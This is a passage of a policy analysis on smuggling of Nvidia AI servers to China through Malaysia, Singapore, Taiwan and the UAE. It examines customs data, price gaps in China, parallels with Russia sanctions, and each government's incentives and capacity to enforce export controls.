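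All this evidence is biased towards old routes. Epoch AI points out that catching a repeat offender reveals earlier shipments, so the authorities detect much more than they intercept. The Keelung indictments came almost a year after the order, and the Supermicro charges came ten months after the busiest weeks. Routes that smugglers opened in 2026 may not become public until 2027 or later.

### What customs statistics can show

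Customs data depend less on which smugglers get caught. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, by Juniewicz for Epoch AI, compares the two countries' records of the same trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, a gap of $3.2 billion.

Smugglers have good reason to lie to Malaysian customs but much less reason to lie in China, where selling these chips is legal. Large-scale smuggling would therefore produce a gap like this one. The gap could also have innocent causes. Countries may classify the same machine differently, and China may attribute a server to Malaysia because a factory there assembled it, even if it arrived from somewhere else. Cargo that only changes planes in a free-trade zone may never count as a Malaysian export. But if even a third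 of the gap is smuggling, the two airport seizures of 2026, worth about $25 million, were tiny by comparison.

To tell whether traffic moved, an analyst would need monthly figures for the gap in Malaysia and its neighbours, not just a two-year total. If Malaysia's gap shrank after July 2025 while Thailand's and Indonesia's grew, dividing their combined increase by Malaysia's decrease would give a rough estimate of displacement.

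Import growth alone is much weaker evidence that smuggling routes moved. Malaysia's imports of graphics processors from Taiwan rose from $627 million in February 2025 to $1.96 billion in March, just after Singapore's raids, according to Tom's Hardware's *GPU imports to Malaysia surge by 3,400% in 2025* (2025). They reached $2.74 billion in April, bringing the total for the first four months of the year to $6.45 billion, compared with $4.877 billion in all of 2024, according to TrendForce's *Malaysia’s April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025).

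The servers in Singapore's fraud cases were already going to Malaysia before the raids, even though the timing suggests that trade moved there from Singapore. Because Singapore supplied the companies and the paperwork, a smuggler responding to the raids would have needed a new buyer on paper, which would not necessarily change how many servers reached Malaysia. Tom's Hardware noted that companies were also stocking up ahead of the AI Diffusion Rule. Malaysia also has large server factories, according to TrendForce's *Malaysia’s AI Chip Curbs Shake Server Supply Chains* (2025), so some imported processors presumably left again legally inside finished machines.

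The same problem will affect any attempt to detect displacement in Thailand, which has its own pipeline of data centres. Thailand Business News' *US AI Chip Curbs Test Thailand's Data Centre Pipeline and Regional Lenders* (2026) puts the China-linked share of data centre capacity in South-East Asia as a whole at roughly 32 to 63 percent. A surge of servers into Bangkok could therefore reflect ordinary data centre construction, smuggling, or construction for Chinese customers who will use the machines remotely.

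### Prices in China

Prices are another test because they reflect all the routes together. If smugglers could replace every blocked shipment at no extra cost, a crackdown would barely change the price in China. The table compares the price of a server with eight B300 chips in China and the United States.

| Date | Price in China | Price in the United States | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 4 million yuan (about $590,000) | $500,000 | 1.2 |
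| April 2026 | 7 million yuan (about $1 million) | $550,000 | 1.9 |
| June 2026 | Over 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) | About $550,000 | 2 |
| September 2026 | $2 million | $500,000–600,000 | 3.3 to 4 |
| November 2026 | $3 million–3.4 million | $500,000–600,000 | 5 to 7 |

The first two rows come from Reuters (Pan, Mo and Chen, 2026). *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*, from Tom's Hardware, gives the June figure, which comes from the *Financial Times*. The last two rows are *Washington Post* figures reported in Shalev's *Banned Nvidia Chips Are Still on Sale in Shenzhen* (2026). The June comparison assumes the US price had not changed since April.

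By late 2025 Singapore had made arrests and Malaysia had introduced its permit, yet Chinese buyers were paying only about 17 percent more than Americans. Taiwanese prosecutors allege a profit of $287,000 a server, which implies that some buyers paid much more. Still, the low markup suggests that the two countries' measures had not made the newest chips scarce, either because smugglers had found other routes or because they had never lost much business. Epoch AI's estimates of smuggled chips are consistent with this, rising from about 169,000 in 2024 to 280,000 in 2025, though the ranges are very wide and the H20 ban raised demand.

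The price rose sharply in 2026. Reuters' sources linked the scarcity to the US prosecution of Supermicro's co-founder in March, which targeted a very large scheme at the supply end. This suggests that smuggling did not fully shift to other routes this time, since those routes evidently did not make up the loss at the old price.

Demand was rising too. Chinese models' share of worldwide AI use, measured by the amount of text processed, rose from 5 percent to 32 percent in the year to March 2026, according to Morgan Stanley figures cited by Reuters. China's customs freeze on legally approved chips also made smuggled ones more valuable. Even servers with the five-year-old A100 tripled in price.

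Resellers in Shenzhen said that B300 servers were out of stock, according to 方 (2026), in *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元*, so some of the highest November quotes may not have led to sales. But B300 rental prices in China rose by almost 10 percent from mid-November, while US rents fell from $7.72 an hour in October to $7.19, so a worldwide shortage is unlikely to explain the higher prices in China. The supply may also change quickly. A dealer called GPU Mart said that the November 2026 rule had caused a surge in B300 sales, according to Stan (2026), in *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale*. Some of those servers could end up in China, in which case a rule against remote use would have increased hardware smuggling.

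### Sensitive goods for Russia after 2022

Economists have better data on Russia because the 2022 sanctions affected thousands of products on known dates. Traders then rerouted many goods through Turkey, the UAE, Central Asia and Hong Kong.

The clearest estimate concerns Russian oil, which was leaving the targeted country rather than entering it. After the European embargo and the price cap, Western countries and their partners cut purchases by about 2 million barrels a day, and about 1.8 million of those went to Asia and Oceania instead, according to *Economic Power in International Trade* (2026). By the measure used here, displacement was about 90 percent.

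Oil is an extreme case because one country's crude can largely replace another's. For machinery, specialised inputs and goods with military uses, the same paper's model assumes that 20 to 50 percent of lost trade recovers, a range the paper does not estimate directly.

AI servers don't fit neatly into either group. A Chinese company has no good substitute for a B300, so it can't change suppliers as easily as a refinery can. But a smuggler only has to change the route, and an extra flight costs little compared with a server worth half a million dollars.

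*How War Distorts International Trade* (2026) estimates that sanctions cut exports from sanctioning countries to Russia by 73 percent on average. It uses data for 2019 and 2023 and a gravity model, which predicts trade between two countries from the size of their economies and the distance between them. The estimate covers only direct exports. A German machine that went to Russia through Kazakhstan would count as an export to Kazakhstan, so Russia's actual loss of goods from sanctioning countries was smaller.

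Researchers can find such detours by comparing sanctioned goods with similar unsanctioned ones. Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov did this in 2023 with Western exports to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Exports of the sanctioned goods rose more, which economic growth in those countries would not readily explain. A similar study of AI chips could compare Thailand's imports of restricted servers with its imports of ordinary ones, although a data centre boom would also raise demand for restricted servers in particular.

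*Watching Trade from Space* (2026) uses satellite images to measure activity at Russian ports before and after the December 2022 oil embargo. If the embargo had caused the rerouting of Russian crude, the change in activity should have grown once it took effect. It did not, because the crude had begun moving to India and China that spring and summer. The test was not very powerful, since the first period had only 189 observations. A chip route that became busy after July 2025 may likewise have been growing before Malaysia acted.

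The United States and Europe also put pressure on the hubs. Turkey stopped the transit of sanctioned goods to Russia in March 2023. That December, President Biden authorised sanctions on foreign banks that handled payments for Russia's military industry. Many banks in Turkey, the UAE and China then delayed or refused payments, and Turkish exports of the most sensitive goods to Russia fell in early 2024. Supplies through mainland China and Hong Kong continued, though it is hard to say how much of the Turkish trade moved there. The threat to banks had a clear advantage over pressure on a single port because it applied to payments whichever country the goods went through.

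### How a crackdown costs smugglers money even if they move

Suppose a smuggler pays $550,000 for each server and has no other costs. The smuggler breaks even when customs officers seize a share of the servers equal to one minus the purchase price divided by the selling price. That share is about 45 percent at a selling price of $1 million and more than 80 percent at $3 million. So when enforcement makes chips scarce and raises their price, smugglers have more reason to take risks, and occasional seizures are unlikely to stop them.

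Smugglers can easily replace a freight route, but their other needs are harder to replace: a company that the server makers will approve, a plausible data centre, somebody to advance the money and sometimes an accomplice at the supplier. An arrest can make all of these useless at once. In the Keelung case, about seven months passed between the takeover of the Japanese company and the signing of the end-user statement. Delay also matters because newer chips keep appearing.

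Chinese buyers bear part of the cost. A buyer with $30 million could have bought about 50 B300 servers at the late 2025 price, but only ten at $3 million each. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance have begun moving their 2027 hardware budgets to Chinese chips, according to a Reuters report cited by 方. This shift is also a form of displacement, and it gives Huawei more customers.

### Action by one hub and by several

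If Thailand and Indonesia had tightened along with Malaysia in the earlier example, smugglers would have had to find other routes for the 700 displaced servers. Perhaps 300 would still have got through, by way of India or Japan. Total smuggling through the region would have fallen by more than twice as much as it did when Malaysia acted alone, even if each government had done no more than Malaysia did.

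Cooperating governments can also combine their records. Singapore may have a record of who bought a server, Taiwan of when it left, and Malaysia of whether it arrived, but none of them can trace the whole journey alone, and a smuggler can exploit that. Malaysia said in November 2026 that it was working with Singapore and the United States against chip smuggling, according to Teoh. The most useful partners may be the places where the servers start out, because smugglers can choose among a dozen transit countries but have to get their servers from a few manufacturers, many of which ship from Taiwan.

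Fulcrum's *The US-China AI Chip War*, in its analysis of the Thai case, described Washington as moving from broad rules to targeted pressure. The November 2026 rule partly reversed that by imposing licence requirements on five countries at once, four of them in South-East Asia. A smuggler cannot avoid the new requirements by moving between those four. The rule does not cover India or Japan, which both appear in earlier cases. Vietnam was in Country Group D:1 in 2024 and 2025, so the most advanced chips already needed a US licence to go there, but some still passed through on their way to China.

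The five countries' customs figures for early 2027 will be the first real test, since the grace period for goods in transit will have ended. A fall in their server imports would not by itself show that smuggling had declined, because honest operators will also be waiting for licences.

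## What Singapore, Malaysia and the UAE gain and lose by cooperating

Smuggling would fall most if several transit countries tightened their controls together, but each government decides for itself whether that is worth the effort. The United States gets the main benefit, which is fewer chips in China. The transit country pays the police and customs officers and may lose Chinese business. In return, it hopes to keep its own supply of chips.

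### Comparing the gains with the costs

A government gains from enforcement if:

fall in the risk of losing chip access × value of that access > lost China-linked business + administrative cost + expected retaliation

Expected retaliation is the damage China might do in response, multiplied by the chance that it does so. The table uses invented numbers for an imaginary country whose access to US chips is worth $10 billion. Its government can stop people smuggling servers out, or it can do that and also turn Chinese customers away from its data centres.

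| Invented figures | Stop smuggling only | Also turn away Chinese customers |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of losing access without enforcement | 30 percent | 30 percent |
| Risk with enforcement | 15 percent | 10 percent |
| Gain | $1.5 billion | $2.0 billion |
| Lost China-linked business | $0.1 billion | $2.5 billion |
| Administrative cost | $0.1 billion | $0.2 billion |
| Expected retaliation | $0.1 billion | $0.4 billion |
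| Net result | +$1.2 billion | −$1.1 billion |

Stopping smuggling costs the hub little because a smuggled server earns it not much more than freight and handling fees. A server that a Chinese company rents in a local data centre brings in rent and electricity payments for years. In the example, turning those customers away as well adds $0.5 billion to the gain and $2.8 billion to the costs, so the government does better to block only smuggling.

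The result also depends on whether Washington rewards the effort. Suppose the US decision to restrict the country's chips hardly depends on its enforcement, so that stopping smuggling lowers the risk only from 30 to 28 percent. The gain is then $0.2 billion, which is less than the $0.3 billion cost of even the cheap option. Malaysia and Singapore may be close to this position, since BIS published no test for escaping the licence requirement of November 2026.

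No government can put exact values into the formula, and any estimate of the change in risk is mostly guesswork. But the other terms differ a good deal between the three hubs.

### Malaysia's data centres and their Chinese customers

Malaysia could gain or lose a great deal by cooperating. Data centre investment reached RM95.8 billion (about US$24 billion) in the first half of 2026, up from RM1.25 billion in 2021, according to Teoh. People in the industry estimate that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of capacity serves the Chinese market, but this figure is rough because Malaysia does not make data centres name their users.

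*'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that Malaysia's 117 approved data centre projects could eventually draw up to 23,500 megawatts. That is almost 17 times today's capacity, so most of the chips Malaysia hopes to host have yet to arrive, and Washington can still withhold them. But the investment figures overstate what Malaysia would lose, because they record approved plans and because much of a data centre's budget goes on imported servers.

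American companies were Malaysia's largest source of approved foreign investment in the first nine months of 2026, with about RM60 billion across all industries. China and Singapore followed with around RM38 billion each. Some of Singapore's total may be Chinese or American money, because foreign companies often invest through subsidiaries there.

Malaysia also sells a lot to the United States. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim puts these exports at RM100 billion, while The News International puts semiconductor trade alone at RM233 billion. The two figures can't cover the same trade, and the larger one may include other goods.

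Anwar has said that the US restrictions could affect tens of thousands of workers in the semiconductor industry, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian PM Anwar wants ministers to assess impact of US chip restrictions* (2026). That industry mostly makes, packages and tests chips for export, while the November rule mainly restricts advanced AI chips coming into Malaysia. Most of those jobs are therefore at risk only if Washington goes further, as BIS has threatened to do with import restrictions against countries that tolerate evasion.

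### The market effects of November 2026

YTL Power, a Malaysian partner of Nvidia, lost an eighth of its market value, or RM5.5 billion, in the week of 10 November as the Megaspeed scandal spread, before BIS had published anything. The scandal affected YTL because Megaspeed's subsidiary Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a YTL data centre in Johor, according to a *New York Times* report cited in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026).

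On 17 November, the day after BIS filed its rule, YTL Power's shares fell by nearly another 10 percent and its parent company's by 8 percent (Latiff and Kok (2026), in *US AI chip curbs threaten Southeast Asia data centre boom, shares tumble*). The sell-off triggered a suspension of intraday short-selling in five stocks (The Star (2026), in *Data centre-related stocks under pressure with five counters triggering IDSS suspension*).

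Lending slowed too. Banking executives told Teoh that about half of financing deals for upcoming data centres had stalled and that they expected delays of up to six months. One said that once the United States starts investigating a company, "no lender will touch you". Banks can therefore make Malaysian companies follow US policy even if the Malaysian government does nothing.

By late November a property consultant in Johor was saying that investors had become more selective and that projects dependent on Chinese customers were likely to have the most trouble. A former manager of a Malaysian project told Mustaffa that up to half of the capacity signed for in South-East Asia "may not happen". He added that operators may have reserved large amounts of electricity early to lock in the price, so some of that capacity might never have been built anyway.

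The boom may already have been slowing. Approvals for data centres and cloud computing totalled RM123.5 billion in the first nine months of the year, with at most RM28 billion in the third quarter, compared with an average of RM48 billion in each of the first two. Quarterly approvals are uneven, so one weak quarter is little evidence of a slowdown, but The Star's *Potential US curb damper on DC boom* (2026) reports that the industry was already facing doubts about financing and returns.

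None of these losses came from Malaysian enforcement. They show roughly how much investors think access to US chips is worth, and that access is a gain from cooperating. Under the November rule, a large data centre that serves Chinese companies needs a US licence whatever Malaysia does, so Malaysia now gives up less by checking on those customers itself.

### What Anwar accepts and refuses

In remarks between 24 November and 6 December 2026, Anwar said Malaysia would respect the conditions that Washington places on American companies but wouldn't extend them to companies from elsewhere. If Chinese investors want to sell back to China, he said, "that is their right" (Fadli (2026), in *Malaysia won't get involved in US-China chip war, says Anwar*). On 1 December he told parliament that Malaysia would reject any condition that stopped companies from China or other countries from investing in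 the country and making chips for their own markets. He said he had already told President Trump this at a meeting in Manila.

It is less clear what Anwar has accepted. According to Fadli, American companies in Malaysia may not export chips to China. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) describes a far stricter rule, under which they may export chips made in Malaysia only to the United States. Neither version matches the November rule. Anwar may have been describing separate trade negotiations, or simplifying.

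In his refusal, Anwar was defending Chinese investment and chips that Chinese companies make in Malaysia. He did not say that a Chinese company could ship an Nvidia server home from Johor, and such a shipment would contradict Malaysia's permit rule. He treats US controls as a matter between the US government and its companies, and said he would take the same view if the Chinese government imposed conditions on Chinese companies. The difficult case is a Chinese company that rents Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre, because Malaysia welcomes the customer and the United States controls the chips. Anwar has so far left that case to US licensing officers.

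Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said on 30 November that the country is not yet in a position to be rigid with either the US or China (The Star, *Pragmatic approach needed in trade with US and China, says Anwar*, 2026). He also told the *South China Morning Post* that foreign investors who want the government to help protect their supply chains should expect to pay for it (interview summarised in The Straits Times, *US chip curbs will not impact Malaysia’s China ties*, 2026).

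The trade agreement that Anwar signed with Trump in October 2025 includes a clause on aligning with US export controls. The agreement caused "public outrage" in Malaysia, according to MalaysiaNow (2025), and critics accused the government of selling out the country's sovereignty. Their criticism had some merit, because under such a clause a change in US law could alter what Malaysian officers must stop at the border without a vote in Malaysia's parliament. The objection is much weaker against the July 2025 permit, because Malaysia can change it at any time, even though it copies the US technical limits.

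By 6 December Anwar had discussed the restrictions with Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, and talks were under way with several other leaders in ASEAN, the South-East Asian regional bloc, on a common position (Malaysiakini's *Johari, Amir to assess impact of US chip export restrictions* (2026)). A common position would make it harder for Washington to play the governments off against each other by offering better chip access to whichever country conceded most.

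### Singapore's reputation as a trading hub

Singapore would lose less than Malaysia from a cut in chip deliveries, but more from a loss of trust. Most of the products Nvidia bills to Singapore never enter the country, so a cut would mainly hurt local data centres and researchers. The greater danger is that suppliers, banks and foreign customs officers start treating every Singapore buyer as suspect. The country's trade is worth about three times its annual economic output, so extra checks on even a small part of it would be expensive.

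Lawrence Wong said in Canberra on 24 November that he did not want Singapore to be "used and abused as a conduit" for getting around US controls, the journalist Wong reported.

Singapore loses little by prosecuting. The companies it has charged bought and resold servers, and the country can easily do without them. Malaysia would lose far more if it turned away the customers that account for half of its data centre capacity. Singapore's losses would grow only if it had to exclude legitimate Chinese companies, many of which have regional headquarters there.

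Singapore also has strong ties to both powers. China is its largest partner in goods trade, while the United States is its largest foreign investor and uses its naval and air bases. Singapore enforces only its own laws, so it can give Washington and Beijing the same answer. Prosecuting fraud doesn't set a precedent for enforcing another country's export controls. But if Singapore stopped shipments simply because the United States had banned them, it would struggle to refuse when China asked for help with Chinese export controls.

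### The UAE's investments and security ties

Of the three countries, the UAE gains the most from cooperating relative to what it loses, and it is the only one with a large, visible reward. G42 loosened its ties to Huawei and other Chinese companies, and in July 2026 Washington let G42 import chips without a licence.

The UAE seems to have given up little in its deal with Washington, which Just Security argues was a poor one for the United States. China is one of the UAE's largest trading partners and an important buyer of Gulf oil, but none of G42's concessions affected that trade. The UAE would lose more if Washington asked it to shut all Chinese customers out of its data centres. The November rule does not require that, only a licence above a certain scale.

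The UAE also has other things to offer the United States, including direct investment on a scale that Malaysia can't match. It relies on American weapons and military support against Iran, which China has shown little interest in replacing, so a dispute with Washington over chips could endanger that support as well as its access to chips.

Sovereignty is also less of a domestic political problem for the UAE. Its national security adviser is also G42's chairman, so the same few people can make commitments to the US government and order the company to keep them. No elected parliament has to approve the terms, and the public may never see them.

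| | Malaysia | Singapore | UAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of chip access | Very high for planned data centres | Moderate, with a much larger stake in its reputation | Very high for the planned AI campus |
| China-linked business at risk | About half of data centre capacity | Some traders, and Chinese regional offices if controls widen | G42's Chinese suppliers and holdings, mostly given up |
| Administrative burden | Heavy, with no record of chip importers | Moderate, through police and customs | Unclear, as little enforcement is public |
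| Known Chinese reaction | Formal complaint in 2025 and an offer of a pact | None over the fraud cases | None over G42's changes |
| Reward from Washington by early December 2026 | None visible | None visible | Licence-free chips for selected buyers |

### What China has said and done

The best-documented case of Chinese pressure concerns the US-Malaysia trade agreement. *Push and pull for Southeast Asia* (Teoh, 2025) reports that China proposed a memorandum of understanding with Malaysia on 27 October 2025, the day after the signing. At a meeting in Beijing on 25 November, Chinese commerce officials expressed "grave concerns" about parts of the agreement and urged Malaysia to consider its "long-term national interests" (*China Demands Malaysia, Cambodia Clarify US Trade Deals*, Bloomberg, 2025). Two days later, the commerce ministry said publicly that such agreements should not "harm China's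 interests" (*China raises serious concerns over some parts of Malaysia-US trade deal*, Wang, 2025). The ministry gave much the same message to Cambodia, which had signed a similar agreement.

Malaysia had sent a delegation to explain the wording. Its trade minister at the time, Tengku Zafrul Aziz, said the Chinese side had needed to put its concerns on record "because of the geopolitical issues" (Bernama's *MALAYSIA HAS CLARIFIED TO CHINA ON ART* (2025)). He later said that Beijing was satisfied. The proposed memorandum would cover "strategic sectors", which usually means technology supply chains such as semiconductors and rare earths. China combined its warning with an offer of closer business ties, and there is no public sign that it followed up with trade penalties.

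A year later, China aimed its criticism at Washington. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that the foreign ministry used that phrase to describe the November 2026 rule. The commerce ministry promised countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Neither statement threatened the five countries named in the rule.

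Anwar said in his *South China Morning Post* interview that China had not raised any concerns about Malaysia's technology arrangements with the United States. That is hard to reconcile with the 2025 complaint, unless he regarded the matter as closed. He had a reason to play down the complaint, since he gave the interview shortly before meeting Xi Jinping.

On the public evidence, China seems to object far more to a written promise to follow US controls than to arrests and seizures, so a government probably risks little retaliation for enforcing its own laws and more for formally adopting Washington's. Singapore has prosecuted Chinese nationals and Malaysia has seized servers without any known Chinese penalty, though China may have applied pressure in private. Beijing would find it awkward to defend people accused of fraud, and punishing a hub could push it closer to Washington and damage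 Chinese companies that rent computing power there. Beijing may also expect the problem to pass. Xu Liping of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences told Teoh that American pressure of this kind "cannot last", because the costs of enforcement and the costs to business become too high.

### Why the governments behave differently

Four explanations are plausible: dependence on US chips, security ties, legal tradition and state capacity. Taiwan is a useful fourth case for comparing them.

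| Explanation | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence on US chips | G42 dropped Huawei; Malaysia told data centres to avoid listed companies | Singapore takes few chips but was the first to prosecute |
| Security ties | Taiwan listed Huawei and prosecuted suppliers' staff | The UAE, a US defence partner, has announced no server prosecution |
| Legal tradition | Singapore uses fraud law and rejects unilateral controls | Malaysia also rejects them but asks exporters for a US licence |
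| State capacity | Singapore's police traced sales and company roles | Malaysia could require importers to register but has not |

Dependence explains why governments act at all, if it includes Singapore's reliance on its reputation with American suppliers. It also fits the timing of G42's changes, which followed the 2023 export limits. Security ties explain Taiwan's conduct fairly well, but for the UAE they explain Washington's treatment of the country better than they explain what its police do.

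Legal tradition mostly affects how countries enforce. Singapore and Malaysia both inherited English common law, yet Singapore relies on fraud charges and Malaysia on permits. State capacity matters more for results. Singapore could work out who had allegedly lied to Dell, while Malaysia had to ask the US government who was importing chips. Part of that gap is Malaysia's choice, since it could keep its own register of importers.

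China-linked business best explains the limits of the three governments' enforcement. Malaysia and Singapore have acted against smuggling or lying, and the UAE's G42 has changed its suppliers. But none of the three governments is known to have acted on its own initiative to bar Chinese companies from renting chips in its data centres. Wen (2026), in *US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to the test*, describes neutrality between Washington and Beijing as part of South-East Asia's appeal to investors. A general ban on Chinese customers would end that neutrality.

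Four cases are too few to settle the question, especially since the UAE may enforce its laws without announcing it. Malaysia will soon provide a better test. If BIS starts refusing licences because it can't tell who uses a data centre, the Malaysian government will have to choose between making operators name their customers and letting projects stall.

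## The limits of enforcement by other countries

Even a government that wants to stop diversion needs a law that forbids what the smuggler did, information about the goods, and officers able to act on that information. If any of these is missing, the case usually fails. In the Megaspeed inquiry, Singapore had capable police and a fraud law, but it could not get the records it wanted from abroad.

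### Four conditions in four countries

| | Singapore | Malaysia | Taiwan | UAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A law that forbids the act | Only if somebody lied | Export permit since July 2025, based on a weapons provision | No clear ban on sending AI servers to China | General export control law, no known permit for AI chips |
| Information about the goods | Good on local companies, poor on what happens abroad | No record of who imports chips | Good, since suppliers and most suspects are local | Little is public |
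| People able to act | Police who can trace sales and hold passports | Customs officers who make seizures, but no announced prosecution | Prosecutors who went from raids to charges in about three months | Unknown |
| A government willing to act | Yes, against dishonesty | Yes, against smuggling | Yes | No public server case |
| Weakest condition | Law | Information | Law | Willingness, on public evidence |

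It is hard to say whether missing information or the law limits Singapore's enforcement more. Missing information held up the Megaspeed case, but the police needed so much of it partly because the law is narrow. Under the present law, prosecutors have to find out whether somebody lied about where the servers were going or who would use them. If Singapore required a permit for AI chips, including those in transit, prosecutors could instead show that the servers had left without one.

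Taiwan's gap is probably the easiest to close, since the government could add AI servers to its control list. Malaysia said on 12 November 2026 that it was looking at a law to supervise data centres and their use of high-performance chips, according to a Reuters report cited in *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준* (박, 2026). Such a law could help close Malaysia's gap by giving officials the list of importers they have been requesting from Washington.

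Enforcement in the UAE is the hardest to assess. A source told Reuters in February 2025 that organised smugglers were sending AI chips to China from Malaysia, Singapore and the UAE, KSL reported. Singapore and Malaysia have since announced cases, but the UAE has not. However, one anonymous source is weak evidence, and the UAE may enforce its laws without publicising it.

### How many chips the public cases cover

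The table counts the servers that authorities in the four countries have seized or named in charges. It assumes eight chips per server, which is common but not universal.

| Country | Servers | Chips | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 917 in the November 2026 charges | 7,336 | No recovery announced |
| Taiwan | 130 in the Keelung case | 1,040 | 74 reached China, 56 stayed in Taiwan |
| Malaysia | 102 in two airport seizures | 816 | Customs holds all of them |
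| UAE | None announced | 0 | None |
| Total | 1,149 | 9,192 | 158 servers stopped |

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought about 466,000 chips into China in 2024 and 2025, with a 90 percent range of 211,000 to 1,086,000. The chips in the table equal about 2 percent of the central estimate, or between 0.8 and 4.4 percent across the range. The 158 servers that never reached China would hold about 1,260 chips, or 0.3 percent of the central estimate.

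These percentages are only a guide to scale. Malaysia made its seizures in 2026, after the period the estimate covers, and nobody has shown that the servers in the Singapore charges reached China. The Singapore figure of 917 is also probably too low, because it covers only what two of Aperia's customers allegedly bought. Epoch AI's figure for the Singapore cases, about 15,600 chips, would raise the total to roughly 17,500, which is still less than 4 percent of the central estimate.

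American prosecutors have named far more chips than the table includes. Epoch AI estimates that the case against Supermicro's co-founder involves about 80,000, almost nine times the table's total. Megaspeed could be another very large case. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, and Nvidia found servers equivalent to about 86,000 at its sites, according to reporting that Epoch AI quotes. The other 50,000 or so might have gone to China or might have been somewhere Nvidia did not look, and Epoch AI's model allows that none were diverted.

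#### Why seizures do not give a catch rate

Seizure records don't show how many chips get past customs, so it would be wrong to conclude that officers catch 0.3 percent of smuggled chips. Malaysian customs seized 102 servers at Kuala Lumpur airport. That would be a tenth of the total if smugglers sent 1,020 servers through the airport, but a hundredth if they sent 10,200. An increase in seizures could mean that officers are searching better or that smugglers are sending more.

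Epoch AI's estimate of total diversion depends partly on a guess about detection, so dividing seizures by it does not reliably show what share of diverted chips is seized. Epoch AI adds up known cases of diversion and scales them up on the assumption that investigators and journalists have found about 25 percent of the total, though it considers rates from 10 to 80 percent. It based the 25 percent figure partly on evidence about tax evasion and corporate fraud. A separate Epoch AI estimate, based on the number of dealers in China and how much each sells, gives a somewhat higher total.

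CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, close to Epoch AI's estimate of 169,000. Epoch AI modelled its dealer estimate on CNAS's work, so the similarity of the two figures is only limited evidence that they are accurate.

Malaysia could better estimate how many undeclared AI servers pass through the airport by opening a random sample of the crates that shippers describe as computer parts, in addition to the ones that look suspicious. If one sampled crate in 200 contained such servers, customs could apply that rate to all crates with that description. Searches based on tip-offs cannot provide this estimate, however many servers they find.

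### The argument against relying on transit countries

Critics of relying on transit countries can point out that these governments' interests differ from Washington's, that each government sees only part of a server's journey, that their court cases take years, and that smugglers change routes in the meantime. On this view, the United States should concentrate on what it controls, mainly licences and the conduct of suppliers.

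Malaysia and the United States have different interests. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim wants Chinese companies to keep investing in Malaysia, and American arguments about China's military are unlikely to change that. But Malaysia has its own reason to seize shipments with false papers, because it wants to keep its supply of chips. Lawfare argued in 2025 that the United States could make continued access to chips depend on commitments from the Gulf states, since no other country could supply high-end chips at scale. The claim about supply is still broadly true. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* forecasts that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

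This reply holds for smuggling but not for data centres that rent chips to Chinese companies, because the host country would lose far more by turning those customers away than by stopping smuggling.

The critics have better evidence for their claim that each government sees only part of the chain. On 12 November 2026, Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs said it had sought information from the United States and "other destination jurisdictions" about servers that went to Malaysia. The next day, according to Teoh, Anwar said Malaysia had received no formal request from Singapore or the United States. The statements could both be accurate if Singapore had asked informally. But the two countries still described their contacts differently after looking into the same trade for about a year and a half.

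In March 2025 Zafrul Aziz, then Malaysia's trade minister, said that Washington had asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips into the country (Fortune, 2025). He formed a task force with the digital minister, but by December 2026 Malaysia still had no list of importers.

But the US government's information is also incomplete, because a buyer can lie on a licence application just as Flying Tiger allegedly lied to its suppliers. These gaps are as much a reason for the US and its partners to combine their records as for the US to give up on those partners.

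Slow trials are a weaker objection. Singapore's first server case has gone on so long that the servers involved are no longer new. But the police took Alice Huang's passport and blocked the sale of Alan Wei's bungalow without waiting for a verdict, and Malaysian customs can seize a smuggled server the day it finds it. American cases, such as the one against Supermicro's co-founder, are also slow.

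Smugglers change routes, though the evidence on how much smuggling shifts to new routes is poor. C4ADS reported in September 2026 that restricted chips were still reaching China, through university purchases as well as shipments through South-East Asia. But the best response to a change of route is to involve more governments.

Despite these limits, the United States still needs transit countries' help, because only local police and customs officers can search a warehouse, seize a server or arrest its owner. If Congress requires chips to report their location, BIS may learn that a server has left its data centre, but someone in the country where it turns up will still have to retrieve it. Even the kind of security agreement David Sacks recommended for the Gulf depends on the host country letting inspectors in.

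Enforcement by the United States alone also has problems. After the Gulf deals of 2025, CEPA, another Washington think tank, called BIS, the agency that enforces US controls, "understaffed, underfunded, and poorly equipped". BIS has since roughly doubled its staff abroad to 25, which is still too few to monitor Asia's ports. Controls that Washington runs alone also burden honest companies. 박 quotes Ong Kian Ming, a former Malaysian deputy trade minister, who told Bloomberg that the US restrictions would reduce demand for AI computing in existing and new data centres in South-East Asia.

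The United States can reasonably rely on transit countries to stop falsely declared cargo and to prosecute people who lie, once it has given them usable evidence. It would be unwise to rely on Malaysia or the UAE to turn away Chinese data-centre tenants. BIS licences are better suited to restricting those tenants, because the host government does not have to choose between Washington and its customers.

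### How American policy weakens cooperation

Some of the weaknesses in foreign enforcement originate with the US government. US prosecutors may have good reasons for giving Singapore so little help over Supermicro, but they cannot expect its police to build a strong case without more. House Democrats have asked for records on the Megaspeed investigation, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). If they receive the records, the public may learn whether American officials deliberately withheld evidence or mishandled requests for it.

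#### Rules that change

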